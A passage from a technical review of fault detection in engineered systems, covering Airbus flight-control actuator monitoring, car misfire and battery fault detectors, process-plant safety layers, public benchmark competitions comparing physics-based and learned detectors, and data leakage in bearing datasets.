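V₀ is the speed the rod would have with no load. It depends on the gap between the rod's commanded and actual positions. ΔP is the hydraulic pressure, S is the piston area, and ΔP_ref is the pressure at which the rod reaches its maximum speed. F_aero is the force of the air on the surface, and F_damp is the resistance of a standby actuator that moves along with the active one.

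Airbus simplified this for the A380 by setting the aerodynamic force to zero and fixing the pressure and the damping coefficient at their most probable values. The computer could instead estimate them from other measurements, but then losing one of those measurements could disable the detector.

When the computer moves an elevator to counter turbulence, the movement appears in both the measured and the predicted position and largely cancels in the residual. A sine wave that enters after the command appears only in the measured position, so it remains in the residual. The method treats the command as fault-free because other monitors check it.

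The computer then splits the residual into frequency bands and, in each band, counts alternate crossings of a positive and a negative threshold. If the thresholds are ±0.5° and the residual oscillates between −1° and 1°, each period adds two crossings, so a rule requiring six would confirm the failure in about three periods. A steady offset adds only one crossing. Counting also takes very little computing, and flight control computers have little capacity to spare.

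Once the count confirms a failure, the computer switches the faulty actuator to passive mode and the standby takes over, without any action by the pilots. A false alarm would leave that surface without a spare actuator even though nothing had failed.

The threshold can only be as low as the model's accuracy allows. In one recorded A380 flight without a fault, the residual of the left inboard elevator often exceeded 0.3° during the first 300 seconds, when the commands changed quickly. In a benchmark that Airbus built with Stellenbosch University, the hydraulic pressure is uncertain, ranging from 15 to 29 newtons per square millimetre around a reference of 21. Because speed is proportional to the square root of pressure, an unloaded rod could move about 15% slower or 18% faster than at the reference.

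Airbus tested the method in simulators and during several hundred hours of flight tests on four A380s, and it met the detection requirements without false alarms. Alone, 300 hours without a false alarm would show only that the false-alarm rate is probably below one per 100 hours. Confidence in the detector therefore depends heavily on the simulations and the physics.

Keijzer and colleagues report that the newer A350 carries a certified detector based on nonlinear filtering. Earlier research with Airbus used a filter of this type to estimate the aerodynamic force and damping during flight, which improves the prediction and allows a lower detection threshold.

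Airbus has also tried detecting faults without the actuator equation. *A Data-Driven Approach to Detect Faults in the Airbus Flight Control System* (Goupil, Urbano and Tourneret, 2016) proposed a detector that uses measures of distance and correlation between signals, and a later version added a support vector machine. Keijzer and colleagues describe these detectors as industrially tested, and the A350's filter as certified and flying.

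Keijzer and colleagues' own design is a research prototype that won a competition on the Airbus benchmark. It computes an upper and a lower bound on its estimation error and raises an alarm when the two cross, which cannot happen in a healthy actuator if the assumed limits on noise and model error hold. They argue that designers will remove structural reinforcements only with such guarantees. They checked the design on only two hours of fault-free flight data.

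### What ADDSAFE tested

ADDSAFE brought Airbus together with universities and research institutes to try more sensitive model-based detectors. The faults included oscillations, jammed ailerons, elevators running away to their limits, and faulty flight sensors. Existing monitors on airliners already detect these faults, but the project aimed to detect them sooner or when they were smaller, so that designers could make the structure lighter.

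The Spanish company Deimos Space, which led the project, tested the 14 designs in 2,200 simulations, 1,200 of them without faults. Nine designs met every target for detection time, false alarms and missed detections. The other five fell slightly short, mostly on detection time, and their designers later corrected this. Only one of the 14 raised any false alarms. That is a good result for the other 13, but 1,200 runs without a false alarm cannot rule out a true rate as high as about one in 400 runs, which would be far too high for a fleet of airliners.

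Three of the designs were ruled out because they needed between 14% and 22% of the flight control computer's maximum capacity, which the project considered unrealistic. Five others needed 2% or less. Some designs also had more than 40 parameters to tune, and these were hard to interpret physically.

Airbus tested five fault detection designs from the ADDSAFE project on its own benches, including a simulator with a real cockpit and real flight control computers. The first versions were not robust enough, and some missed faults in specific configurations. The teams fixed these problems over several test campaigns, the last of which Airbus paid for itself. The project ended before any flight test, and according to CORDIS, Airbus still considered the methods quite complex. A later European project, RECONFIGURE, combined fault detection with control laws that adapt to faults. It reached a readiness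 level of 4, according to CORDIS's *Final Report Summary* on that project, while ADDSAFE reached 5 to 6. Level 9, the top of the scale, means proven in operation.

Learned detectors fit more easily into maintenance, where an alert leads to an inspection and a mechanic decides whether to change the part. Airlines and manufacturers analyse recorded flight data on the ground to predict which parts will need replacing, and helicopter operators monitor gearbox vibration for a similar purpose.

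### On-board diagnostics in cars

Cars have fault detectors partly because regulators demand them. The California Air Resources Board's on-board diagnostics rules (OBD II) require a monitor for engine misfires, according to *ML Based Misfire Prognostics using Connected Vehicle Data* (2022). A misfire wastes fuel, raises emissions and can damage the engine. If the misfire rate exceeds a threshold, the car stores a trouble code and alerts the driver.

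Aston Martin's *DB9 OBD II Diagnostic Manual* (2004) describes one such system. Most of its checks are knowledge-based and quite simple. Three sensors measure the position of the accelerator pedal, and if one goes out of range the engine computer uses the others. Oxygen sensors before and after the catalytic converter should give different signals, because a working converter evens out the oxygen content of the exhaust.

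For some checks, a car's computer disturbs the system itself instead of waiting for the driver's actions to do so. To test the fuel tank for leaks, it closes a valve, draws a slight vacuum and measures how quickly the vacuum decays. To test an oxygen sensor, it changes the mixture of air and fuel and measures the response.

As parts age, the engine computer makes larger corrections to the fuel supply and stores them in a table. These corrections keep the exhaust normal, which can mask a fault, so the fuel monitor checks the table. It declares a fault when the corrections reach their limit and the remaining deviation also becomes too large.

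For most of these monitors, the fault has to be present on two drives before the dashboard lamp comes on. The lamp goes off after three drives without the fault. When the lamp comes on, the driver decides when to visit a garage, where a mechanic reads the stored codes.

### Misfires and the neural network in the DB9

Each combustion pushes the crankshaft round, so a misfire makes the shaft lose a little speed. If the rotating parts have moment of inertia I and turn at angular speed ω, losing the work W of one combustion slows them by a fraction of roughly

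W / (Iω²)

For the same W, that fraction is 36 times smaller at 6,000 revolutions per minute than at 1,000.

Misfires are harder to detect in engines with many cylinders. In a four-stroke engine each cylinder fires once every two turns, so a V12 at 6,000 revolutions per minute fires 600 times a second, compared with 200 for a four-cylinder engine at the same speed. The V12's computer has 1.7 milliseconds per firing, and the other cylinders keep turning the crankshaft when one misfires.

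*Aston Martin DB9 is High-Tech Under the Hood* (Thomas, 2004) describes how Ford, which owned Aston Martin at the time, used a neural network to detect misfires in the car's V12 engine. Ford's engineers said that conventional computing could not meet the legal requirements on a V12, so they ran the network on a separate chip that cost about $5. Thomas, who was writing for Ford, calls it the first neural network in an engine control module. Aston Martin's manual confirms that the car had one. It lists a "Neural Net Misfire Monitor" that relies particularly on crankshaft acceleration, and a trouble code for a memory error in the neural network's own processor.

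The engineers trained the network on drives in which they forced the engine to misfire in many ways. They held back about 30% of the data for testing, then tested the network again on data from a second DB9. That is a better check than many of the bearing studies made, although the two cars are very similar. *Detection of Engine Misfire Events using an Artificial Neural Network* (2004) describes a similar hardware network, also trained on known misfires, which puts very little load on the engine's main processor.

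In the DB9, a counter tracks the misfires that the network detects. When the count reaches a critical value, the engine computer turns on the warning lamp and shuts down the misfiring cylinder to protect the catalytic converter. The counter matters because a V12 at 3,000 revolutions per minute fires 18,000 times a minute. If the network wrongly flagged one firing in 1,000, it would report 18 misfires a minute in a healthy engine. *Misfire Detection Including Confidence Indicators Using a Hardware Neural Network* (2006) added a measure of confidence to each decision.

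Thomas quotes Craig Stephens, the engineer in charge, as saying that false alarms are a more serious error than missed faults because they send customers to a garage for problems that do not exist. That ranking makes sense for misfires, since a missed one would usually harm the catalytic converter and the air rather than the people in the car, but it would make much less sense for an aircraft's elevator.

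Modern cars also use more limited forms of learning. According to Aston Martin's manual, the DB9 has to relearn ignition and other corrections if its computer loses power. It does this while slowing from above 55 mph with the throttle closed. Aston Martin's *Procedure to learn engine misfire corrections* (2017) asks technicians to repeat the learning procedure on the later DB11 after they replace the engine computer or update its software. *ML Based Misfire Prognostics using Connected Vehicle Data* trains a network on data sent from cars to predict misfire problems early, so that the manufacturer can fix them with a software update. Its stated aim is to reduce warranty costs.

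### Batteries in electric cars

Electric cars monitor their batteries with voltage and temperature sensors, and the battery management system raises an alarm when readings pass set limits. Many cars also upload their readings, and researchers have used these records to develop machine-learning fault detectors.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Realistic fault detection of li-ion battery via dynamical deep learning*, published one of the first large collections of charging records, with over 690,000 from 347 cars, 55 of them faulty. Engineers had confirmed the faults after drivers reported problems. They removed data recorded at or near a failure, so a detector had to find the fault at least days before the failure.

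An ordinary autoencoder reconstructs all the signals together, so it can flag a healthy battery just because someone charged it in an unusual way. Zhang and colleagues instead separated causes from effects. Their network condenses a charging record into a few numbers that describe the battery. It then predicts the voltage and temperature from those numbers, the current and the state of charge. The prediction error is the residual. Like the tank's parity relation, the network tests whether the response fits the input, but it learns the relation from car data instead of taking it from equations. A car's overall score is the average of the largest errors across its charging records.

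The study also estimated what each method would cost in faults and inspections:

| Detector | AUROC | Cost per car per year, in yuan |
|---|---|---|
| Network of Zhang and colleagues | 88.6% | 850 |
| Ordinary autoencoder | 72.8% | 1,330 |
| Graph deviation network, which learns links between signals | 70.3% | 1,260 |
| Gaussian process model | 66.6% | 1,620 |
| Variation between readings | 55.6% | 1,690 |
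| Support vector data description | 51.5% | 1,520 |

The detectors rank differently by cost than by AUROC because a manufacturer runs a detector at only one threshold. At its cheapest threshold, the best network caught about half the faulty cars. Catching more would have meant inspecting so many healthy cars that the total cost rose. The study put the fault rate at between 0.038% and 0.075%, based on 1.2 million cars. At 0.05%, a fleet of 100,000 would have 50 faulty cars, and the network would miss about 25. The cost estimate covers only direct costs, so a manufacturer that also considered its reputation or the risk of a garage fire would choose a lower threshold.

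Newer studies have more cars or more detailed labels. *Model-Constrained Deep Learning for Online Fault Diagnosis in Li-ion Batteries* (Cao and colleagues, 2025) released 18.2 million records from 515 cars, covering four types of safety failure. *SynForceNet* (Chen, Su and Zheng, 2026) cites a study by Yang and colleagues of 10,154 cars at 30 public charging stations. That study has by far the most cars, but only 21,175 charging sequences, about two per car.

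Chen and colleagues trained a one-class network on healthy data from 20 cars and reported that its precision, the share of alarms that are real, was on average 28% better than that of other learned methods. Only about 0.037% of their samples were anomalous, but half the samples in their test sets were. A detector that caught 90% of anomalies with a 5% false-alarm rate would have 95% precision on such a test but less than 1% on the original data.

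*Cross-modal topology decodes battery faults from sparse voltage snapshots* (Li, Che and colleagues, 2026) also identifies the type of fault: uneven cells, abnormal self-discharge, abnormal loss of capacity, or an internal short circuit. The data come from 99 cars in service, and engineers labelled the faults after recalling the cars and testing or dismantling the battery packs.

The method needs only 500 seconds of voltage readings, taken every ten seconds around the end of a charge. It subtracts the pack's median voltage from each cell's voltage, so the healthy cells act as the reference for a faulty one. It then converts the difference into three images that bring out patterns over time, and a neural network combines the images with the original sequence. In one case it detected a fault that had shifted the cell's voltage by about 3 millivolts.

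Its average accuracy was 0.96 and its F1 score 0.84. The F1 score is more informative because most samples are healthy and, according to the study, high accuracy can hide missed faults. The scores come from five-fold cross-validation, in which each fifth of the data serves once as the test set. If samples from one car fell into several fifths, the scores would be higher than the network would achieve on a new car. The method has been developed for batteries with nickel-based cathodes, and lithium iron phosphate batteries will need further work because their voltage barely changes as they charge.

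These studies all use recorded data, and road trials are much smaller. *Multi-model collaborative early warning for battery systems with integrated fiber optic sensors* reports on seven cars fitted with optical fibres that measure temperature at many points in the battery. The cars ran for up to two years, for a total of 1,284 vehicle-days. The trial is good evidence that the sensors survive in a car, but at the fault rates Zhang and colleagues estimated, seven cars would almost certainly never develop a serious fault on their own.

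### Process plants

A process plant usually has several layers of protection. The control system keeps each variable near its set point. If a variable passes a limit, an alarm sounds and an operator decides what to do. If the operator does not act in time, a safety instrumented system with its own sensors, logic and valves shuts the process down automatically.

The tank example shows why the last layer has to be separate. Suppose a fault makes the level sensor read 1.0 too low. The controller, with its set point of 2, adds water until the reading is 2.0, so the true level rises to 3.0. A high-level alarm at 2.5 does not sound because it uses the same sensor. A safety system with its own sensor, set to stop the pump at 2.7, would prevent the tank from overfilling. For this reason IEC 61511, the safety standard for the process industry, calls for the control system to be independent enough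 that its faults do not compromise the safety functions.

Safety systems often have three sensors and act when two of them agree. Suppose each sensor independently has a 1% chance of being stuck at "normal" and a 1% chance of being stuck at "too high":

| Arrangement | Misses a dangerous level | Shuts down a healthy plant |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 1% | 1% |
| Two sensors, either can act | 0.01% | 2% |
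| Two sensors, both must agree | 2% | 0.01% |
| Three sensors, any two must agree | 0.03% | 0.03% |

Adding a second sensor reduces one kind of error but doubles the other, while adding two reduces both. The figures assume that the sensors fail independently, so they would be wrong if all three shared a blocked pipe. The logic is simple, usually a comparison with a fixed limit, so an engineer can easily test every case.

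Multivariate monitoring, such as PCA, normally sits outside this chain and only advises operators. Its alarms do not distinguish between a leak, a faulty sensor and a neighbour drawing water, which need different responses. It also raises too many false alarms to trigger automatic shutdown. If healthy readings exceed the alarm limit 1% of the time, checking once a minute would produce about 14 false alarms a day. Operators can tolerate this only if the monitor waits for several crossings in a row before raising an alarm.

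Learned fault detection may suit large battery installations for storing electricity, because they contain huge numbers of nearly identical cells. *Realistic multi-fault diagnostics of millions-scale Li-ion batteries with rapid unsupervised learning* (2026) tested a detector that needs no labelled faults on production data from over 128,000 devices. It was right for 97.33% of devices and 99.66% of cells, and laboratory tests on recalled batteries confirmed faults such as low capacity and tiny short circuits. If the device figure applies to the whole dataset, the detector misjudged about 3,400 devices. An operator could check that many over time, but disconnecting them all automatically would be impractical.

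## Which methods do better when tested on the same system?

Most results so far come from developers who tested their own detectors on data they had chosen, which makes the detectors hard to compare. A few research groups have run public tests in which several teams worked with the same machine, faults and scoring rules. The machines include a wind turbine, an aerospace power system, a chemical plant, a car engine and two spacecraft. No kind of detector did best in every test, and only the wind turbine test directly compared several physics-based detectors with a learned one.

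### The wind turbine competition

In *Fault Tolerant Control of Wind Turbines*, Odgaard, Stoustrup and Kinnaert published a computer model of a three-bladed turbine with faults in its sensors, actuators and drive train. An actuator adjusts each blade's pitch, its angle about its long axis, to catch more or less wind. The turbine has two sensors for each blade's pitch, two for the rotor speed and two for the generator speed.

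Odgaard and Stoustrup (2012), in *Results of a Wind Turbine FDI Competition*, compared five detectors that teams had designed for this turbine. (FDI stands for fault detection and isolation.) One was a support vector machine that learned from simulated data with and without each fault. The other four relied mainly on physics:

- a bank of observers, with one estimator for each fault;
- a mixture of parity relations, Kalman filters and comparisons between duplicate sensors, with counters that turn repeated threshold crossings into an alarm;
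- an observer for the drive train combined with Kalman filters for the rest of the turbine;
- residuals that a program generated and selected automatically.

The teams had designed their detectors for one published sequence of faults. Odgaard and Stoustrup added six sequences with the same faults at other times, up to 500 seconds earlier, so that each fault occurred in different wind. The wind data were recorded at a real wind park.

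Each table cell gives the average time to detection, then the average number of false alarms per simulation, then the share of missed detections if there were any. Dashes replace two results whose published average is not between the published minimum and maximum.

| Fault | Support vector machine | Bank of observers | Mixture with counters | Observer and Kalman filters | Automatic residuals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
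| 1. Pitch sensor stuck at 5° | 0.02 s, 0 | 0.02 s, 0 (3% missed) | 0.03 s, 0 | 10.3 s, 0.9 | 0.04 s, 0 |
| 2. Pitch sensor reads 20% high | 47 s, 0 (56% missed) | 45 s, 22 (56% missed) | 69 s, 0 (67% missed) | 19 s, 1.0 | 14 s, 3.1 |
| 3. Pitch sensor stuck at 10° | 0.02 s, 0 | 0.54 s, 4 (3% missed) | 0.04 s, 0 (3% missed) | 10.4 s, 1.4 | 0.05 s, 1.6 |
| 4. Rotor-speed sensor stuck | 0.11 s, 0 | 0.33 s, 0 | 0.02 s, 1 | – | 0.10 s, 3.4 |
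| 5. Two speed sensors wrong by 10% | 26 s, 0 (3% missed) | 0.01 s, 117 | 3.0 s, 0.8 | 31 s, 0.3 (14% missed) | 9.5 s, 2.4 |
| 6. Pressure drop in a pitch actuator | always missed | 11 s, 2 | 12 s, 22 | 24 s, 0.03 | 16 s, 3.7 |
| 7. Air in a pitch actuator's oil | always missed | 26 s, – | 13 s, 2 | 34 s, 0 | 32 s, 1.3 |

The support vector machine detected stuck sensors about as fast as the best physics-based detectors, and it raised no false alarms on any sensor fault. But it never detected either actuator fault, while all four physics-based detectors found both in every simulation, usually after 10 to 35 seconds.

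Stuck sensors are easy to detect on this turbine because their readings can be compared with those of a duplicate sensor. A weak actuator moves the blade too slowly, but both sensors measure the slow movement correctly, so comparing them doesn't reveal the fault. Detecting it, like detecting the leak in the tank, requires some prediction of how the system should respond to a command.

Some of the fast detection times are weak evidence that the method recognised the fault. The bank of observers, for example, raised an alarm 0.01 seconds into fault 5, but it also raised 117 false alarms per simulation.

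How easily Fault 2 can be detected depends on the operating point. The faulty sensor reads 20% high, so it is wrong by 2° when the blade is at 10° but by only 0.1° when the blade is at 0.5°. Several of the shifted sequences put this fault in weak wind, when the pitch angles are small, and all the detectors had trouble with it there. Similarly, all five detectors found Fault 8, an offset in the generator's torque, only in the original sequence, when the offset was large compared with the torque.

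None of the five teams tried to detect fault 9, a change in the friction of the drive train. Simani, Farsoni and Castaldi (2018) point out that drive-train faults are hard to diagnose on a single turbine and easier to find by comparing turbines across a wind farm. A later competition used a wind farm, and *Evaluation of wind farm controller based fault detection and isolation* (2015) describes its top three entries.

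The support vector machine ranked first in the turbine competition, the bank of observers second and the mixture with counters third, according to Jung, Khorasgani and colleagues in *Analysis of fault isolation assumptions when comparing model-based design approaches*. They argue that such a ranking is hard to interpret because the teams made different assumptions. All five teams relied on the benchmark's list of possible faults. The winning team also relied on training examples of those faults, and the shifted sequences contained the same faults at the same sizes. Four of the five teams assumed, at least in part of their design, that only one fault occurs at a time, which was true in nearly all the tests.

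At least two designs also used exoneration, which means treating a residual that raises no alarm as proof that none of the faults it responds to is present. The bank of observers, for example, diagnosed a sensor fault if one of two tests raised an alarm and an actuator fault if both did. It would therefore misdiagnose a weak actuator fault that triggered only one test as a sensor fault.

The team with the automatic residuals did not assume single faults or exoneration, and it used only fault-free data to set up its tests. It finished outside the top three, but Odgaard and Stoustrup found that its detector did better relative to the others as the faults were moved further from their original times. An operator who doesn't know in advance which faults to expect might reasonably prefer it to the winner.

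### The 2009 diagnosis competition

The turbine competition included no purely logical or probabilistic detectors. Several such detectors had competed in 2009 on ADAPT, a laboratory electrical power system at NASA's Ames Research Center. Its batteries, inverters, relays and circuit breakers supply loads such as pumps, fans and lights, much as they would on an aircraft or spacecraft. *First International Diagnosis Competition* (Kurtoglu, Narasimhan and colleagues) describes how the organisers caused faults in the hardware, for instance by tripping a breaker by hand, and in software, by altering sensor readings or blocking commands.

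The competition had a small version with 37 components and a large one with 173. In the small version, all relays stayed closed, so any noticeable change in a reading came from a fault. In the large version, commands opened and closed relays during the test, which made the readings jump even when nothing was wrong.

Six programs entered the large version, which had 120 scenarios, 40 with no fault and 80 with one to three. The counts below are calculated from the published rates.

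| Program | Method | False alarms | Missed faults | Correct, of 120 | Average detection time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProADAPT | Bayesian network | 3 | 11 | 106 | 6.0 s |
| StanfordDA | Optimisation over a linear circuit model | 14 | 4 | 102 | 3.9 s |
| HyDE | Consistency with a discrete model | 0 | 24 | 96 | 17.6 s |
| Wizards of Oz | Consistency with a static model | 24 | 7 | 89 | 30.7 s |
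| RODON | Consistency with a simulation | 26 | 7 | 87 | 3.5 s |
| Fault Buster | Multivariate statistics and a neural network | 57 | 12 | 51 | 14.1 s |

A Bayesian network is a diagram of components and sensors with probabilities attached to the links between them. The program uses the sensor readings to calculate how likely each fault is. The three consistency-based programs follow Reiter's theory more closely.

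ProADAPT scored highest on both versions of the test system, and on the small one it was right in 60 of 62 scenarios. Its developers, Ricks and Mengshoel, report more than 96% accuracy in *The ProADAPT System in the 2009 Diagnostic Challenge Competition* (2009). That matches its official result on the small system, but on the large one it was right in only 88% of scenarios.

The organisers nevertheless named RODON the official winner for both versions, because the ProADAPT and StanfordDA teams had already done funded work on ADAPT. That earlier work makes it hard to say how much of ProADAPT's lead came from its method and how much from its team's familiarity with the hardware.

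Fault Buster did worst on the large system, with a false alarm in nearly half of all scenarios. It was the only entry built on multivariate statistics, so it is a small sample of the data-based approach. On the small system it was right in 47 of the 62 scenarios, as many as one of the two HyDE entries. RacerX, a much simpler program, raised an alarm when a filtered sensor value changed by more than a set percentage. It was right in 55 scenarios, behind only ProADAPT and RODON, and it was the fastest at 0.13 seconds. RacerX could not isolate faults, and its team did not enter it on the large system, where commanded switching would have triggered it constantly.

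Some of the false alarms on the large system had little to do with the choice of method. In one scenario, a relay received a command to open, but its position sensor still read "closed" when the next set of readings arrived 51 milliseconds later. Half a second after that, it read "open". This delay is normal for the hardware and appeared in the sample data, but any program that did not allow for it would report a stuck relay.

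Two people also entered the same diagnosis engine, HyDE, with different models of the small system. One version waited for readings to settle before running a diagnosis. It took 13.2 seconds on average to detect a fault, missed 15 faults and raised no false alarms. The other version did not wait. It took 0.13 seconds on average and missed two faults, but raised seven false alarms. This suggests that the modeller's decisions can matter as much as the choice of algorithm.

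The organisers also ran a test on digital circuits with up to 3,512 components. All three entries used logical methods, and their scores fell steeply as the circuits grew. Kurtoglu and colleagues attribute the drop to the circuits themselves, because many different faults in a large circuit produce the same outputs and no program could tell them apart. This is the same problem as identical columns in a fault signature matrix, on a much larger scale.

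### Tennessee Eastman and its three awkward faults

Researchers have tested learned detectors on the Tennessee Eastman process since Downs and Vogel published it in 1993. The usual dataset has 52 measurements and 20 faults. In *A comparison study of basic data-driven fault diagnosis and process monitoring methods*, Yin, Ding and colleagues (2012) compared the standard data-driven methods on it, including the conditions each requires and how much computation it takes.

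Chiang and Braatz combined data from normal operation with a causal map, drawn partly from a plant engineer's knowledge, that shows which variables influence which. Their method looks for pairs of variables whose usual dependence has broken down. It detected and identified faults better than purely data-driven methods such as PCA, including faults that were not known in advance and several faults at once. The comparison is old, but it is one of the few on this process to include a method that uses engineering knowledge.

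Later studies mostly compare neural networks with each other. Hartung, Franks and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Anomaly Detection on Tennessee Eastman Process Data*, ranked 27 deep detectors that learn from healthy data. They gave each method up to 24 hours of computing time for tuning and scored it on simulated runs with the 20 faults. F1 scores ranged from 0.907 to 0.970, and BeatGAN, a generative network, scored highest. Methods that reconstruct their input did best on average, ahead of forecasting methods, and a plain autoencoder ranked third overall.

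One of the 27 detectors was an untrained network. It came 11th, ahead of 16 trained detectors, with an F1 of 0.9333. Seven of the trained detectors had the same F1 to four decimal places. All eight probably did best by marking every sample as faulty, which would give exactly this score if seven-eighths of the samples were faulty. If so, the best network scored less than 0.04 above what a detector can get without distinguishing faulty samples from normal ones. Hartung and colleagues note that all the methods scored high, which they think may be because the faults are synthetic, and they expect real plant data to be considerably harder. They also describe older, shallower methods as inadequate for such data but did not include any in the ranking, so it doesn't show whether a deep network beats PCA.

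Many comparisons with PCA leave out faults 3, 9 and 15. Fault 3 is a step in the temperature of one of the feeds, fault 9 is a random variation in the same temperature, and fault 15 is a sticking valve in the condenser's cooling water. *Deep Compression of Neural Networks for Fault Detection* (2021) says these faults are excluded as a "common rule" because they cause no observable change in the mean, the variance or higher-order variances of the data.

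Excluding these three faults can raise a method's average substantially. In *Explainability* (2021), a deep network reached a detection accuracy of 96.43% without them, compared with an average detection rate of 72.35% for dynamic PCA combined with a classifier. If the network raised alarms on only 5% of the samples from the three excluded faults, a rate possible by chance, its average over all 20 faults would be about 83%.

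Calling the three faults undetectable is probably too strong. *Hierarchical Deep Recurrent Neural Network based Method for Fault Detection and Diagnosis* (2020) reports that dynamic PCA doesn't help much with them, but that PCA combined with cumulative sums can detect them, though only relatively long after they start. The CUSUM test found the tank's leak in the same way.

*Fault Detection and Identification using Bayesian Recurrent Neural Networks* divides the process's faults into controllable faults, faults from which the controller brings the plant back to normal, and faults that need an operator to intervene. It requires a high detection rate for the last two groups, where the plant has left its normal operation. On that view, missing a small change in feed temperature is tolerable because the controller compensates for it. A sticking valve seems to me a different kind of fault, because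 it is a worn part that a mechanic could replace.

 Plants would usually want to know about it.

More recent studies use an extended simulator with 28 faults and several operating modes. *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection through Mass Repulsing Optimal Transport* (2025) compares anomaly detectors on it and warns that a detector trained in one mode may not work in another. *Product-Aware Deep Autoencoders for Robust Process Monitoring in Multi-Product Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) uses three modes. In one, the plant makes equal amounts of its two products, and in another it makes nine times as much of one as of the other. These tests are harder than the original, but they still compare only learned detectors.

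### A real engine with an incomplete model

With a simulated benchmark, anyone who has the simulator can generate as much training data as they like or extract the underlying equations, neither of which is possible with a real plant. *A fault diagnosis benchmark of technical systems with incomplete data* (Jung, Frisk and colleagues, 2025) describes LiU-ICE, a benchmark from Linköping University designed to avoid this weakness. It uses recordings from a real four-cylinder Volvo engine on a test bench and a physical model that has 94 equations but no parameter values.

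The training data consist of eight half-hour driving cycles, one healthy and seven with a fault. Each fault is either an error in one of three sensors (intercooler pressure, intake manifold pressure or air flow) or a leak in the intake manifold. The test data include fault sizes the teams had not seen. For example, the faulty manifold-pressure sensor always read too low in the training data but too high in some of the test recordings.

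Six teams presented solutions in 2024. Anna Sztyber-Betley, of Warsaw University of Technology, trained small networks on healthy data to predict each signal from others, then trained classifiers on the prediction errors. Her attempt to isolate faults from the structure of the physical model alone failed, partly because feedback loops made the residuals in one analysis sensitive to every fault. After the competition, she checked her detector on the test data for the manifold-pressure sensor. It did well when the error had the same sign as in training but isolated the fault poorly when the sign was reversed. The results also varied widely when she retrained the same networks from different starting points.

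A team from the University of Bergamo relied more on physics. They used known engine equations to choose which signals to relate to each other, and continuously re-estimated the coefficients of four simple formulas. A fault then appears as a change in a coefficient. For the tank, this would mean re-estimating the 0.9 and the 0.5 at every step and raising an alarm when either drifts. The team tested the detector on each of the eight recordings after calibrating it on the other seven. It was right on 82% to 95% of the data, depending on the recording, and on 91% of the healthy recording.

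A team from Central South University in China compared the distribution of the latest 50 samples with stored distributions for each fault, and tested its method on the training data. The three teams' figures can't be ranked because one team tested on new fault sizes, another on recordings left out of training, and the third on its training data.

*The DX Competition 2025 and Its Benchmarks*, by Pill, Jung and colleagues, describes a competition that used the engine benchmark again, as one of three. This time the organisers scored the entries on a city driving cycle that the teams had not received. Coursey and colleagues won with 71.2 points, ahead of 60.5 for second place, although their autoencoder had not been trained on city driving and raised false alarms more than half the time. Its false-alarm rate on the fault-free city cycle was 91%.

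Such a detector could win because the score is the average of the detection rate (100% for the winner), the isolation accuracy (66.2%) and 100% minus the false-alarm rate (47.4%). A detector that raised an alarm at every moment would be useless in a car, but with the same isolation accuracy it would have scored 55.4, only five points behind second place.

This is still the strongest recent comparison among these, because the data came from a real engine and the final test used driving conditions that nobody could tune for. The final test left out the leak, the fault that Coursey and colleagues had found hardest. The organisers also withheld the parameter values, so the comparison can't show how a well-calibrated physical model would have done.

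### Spacecraft telemetry

*European Space Agency Benchmark for Anomaly Detection in Satellite Telemetry* (2024) has the longest recordings. It contains real telemetry from three missions and uses two of them for testing, with recordings that cover 84 and 21 months. Machine-learning specialists designed the evaluation around the needs of the engineers who operate the agency's spacecraft.

The best detector seems to depend on the spacecraft subsystem. On the longer mission, PCA works best for one subsystem, while Matrix Profile, a method that looks for stretches of a signal unlike any other, works better for another. Choosing a method for each subsystem works better on average than using any single method for all of them.

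A public competition on these data was running on Kaggle in June 2025, according to *Trojan Horse Hunt in Time Series Forecasting for Space Operations* (2025). *Toward Deployable Satellite Anomaly Detection* (July 2026) compared detectors trained with and without labelled anomalies on both missions. These comparisons are also between data-driven methods. Physics-based detection would need a model of each of a spacecraft's many subsystems.

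### How rarely the two kinds have met

The tests differ in what they can show about physics-based and learned detectors:

| Test | System | Competitors | What was new in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wind turbine | Simulation with recorded wind | Four physics-based, one learned | Timing of the faults |
| ADAPT | Real hardware | Mostly logical, probabilistic or physics-based, one statistical | Scenarios, with known types of fault |
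| Tennessee Eastman | Simulation | Almost all learned | Faults, for detectors trained only on healthy data |
| LiU-ICE | Real engine | Learned, some using physical structure | Fault sizes in 2024, driving cycle in 2025 |
| Spacecraft telemetry | Real missions | Learned or statistical | Later telemetry |

Only the turbine competition compared several tuned physics-based detectors with a learned one on the same faults. The learned detector had an advantage because it was trained on examples of those faults, and the physics-based detectors had one because their equations closely matched the simulator that produced the test data. Both advantages would shrink on a real turbine, but the competition results don't show which would shrink more.

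Most comparisons test methods from a single family. Hartung and colleagues compared only neural networks, and as recently as November 2026, *Fault Detection under Uncertainty* compared observers with each other on a wind farm benchmark. Such studies help engineers only after they have decided which kind of detector to build.

A more decisive test would give every team the same healthy recordings and the same partial model, and withhold some types of fault entirely, as well as some fault sizes. The organisers would set each detector's threshold to give the same number of false alarms on new healthy data before comparing missed faults and detection delays. Jung, Khorasgani and colleagues also recommend specifying in advance how small the faults can be, how they develop over time and how many can occur together, so that every team knows which assumptions are safe.

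Such a test should also record the teams' working hours. Kurtoglu and colleagues acknowledge that their measures left out the effort of building the models and updating them when the system changes. A company with one engine type and 20 years of production ahead may easily justify a month of modelling, while a plant that changes its equipment every year may never finish its models.

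## How far can published scores for learned detectors be trusted?

Outside such competitions, developers mostly test learned detectors on public recordings, and the scores are often close to perfect. Vieira, Bauler and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a more realistic evaluation of machine learning models*, examined 18 papers from 2025 on bearing faults. Seventeen reported results of 97% or better, and none described a test on bearings that were not in the training data.

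### The same bearing in training and test

The Case Western Reserve University data, the most widely used bearing recordings, show how a near-perfect score can arise. According to Rosa, Braga and Silva (2024), in *Benchmarking deep learning models for bearing fault diagnosis using the CWRU dataset*, the university's researchers cut pits 0.18 to 0.71 mm wide into bearings by electro-discharge machining, which erodes metal with sparks. They ran each damaged bearing in a motor at four loads and recorded about ten seconds of vibration at each load. Each fault condition comes from a single bearing, and there is only one pair of healthy bearings.

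A classifier can therefore score well by recognising individual bearings, because each one vibrates in its own way and, in these data, nearly always has the same label. If recordings of one bearing are in both the training and test sets, a network can label the test recordings correctly by memorising that bearing's vibration pattern, without having learned what damage looks like in general. This is called data leakage.

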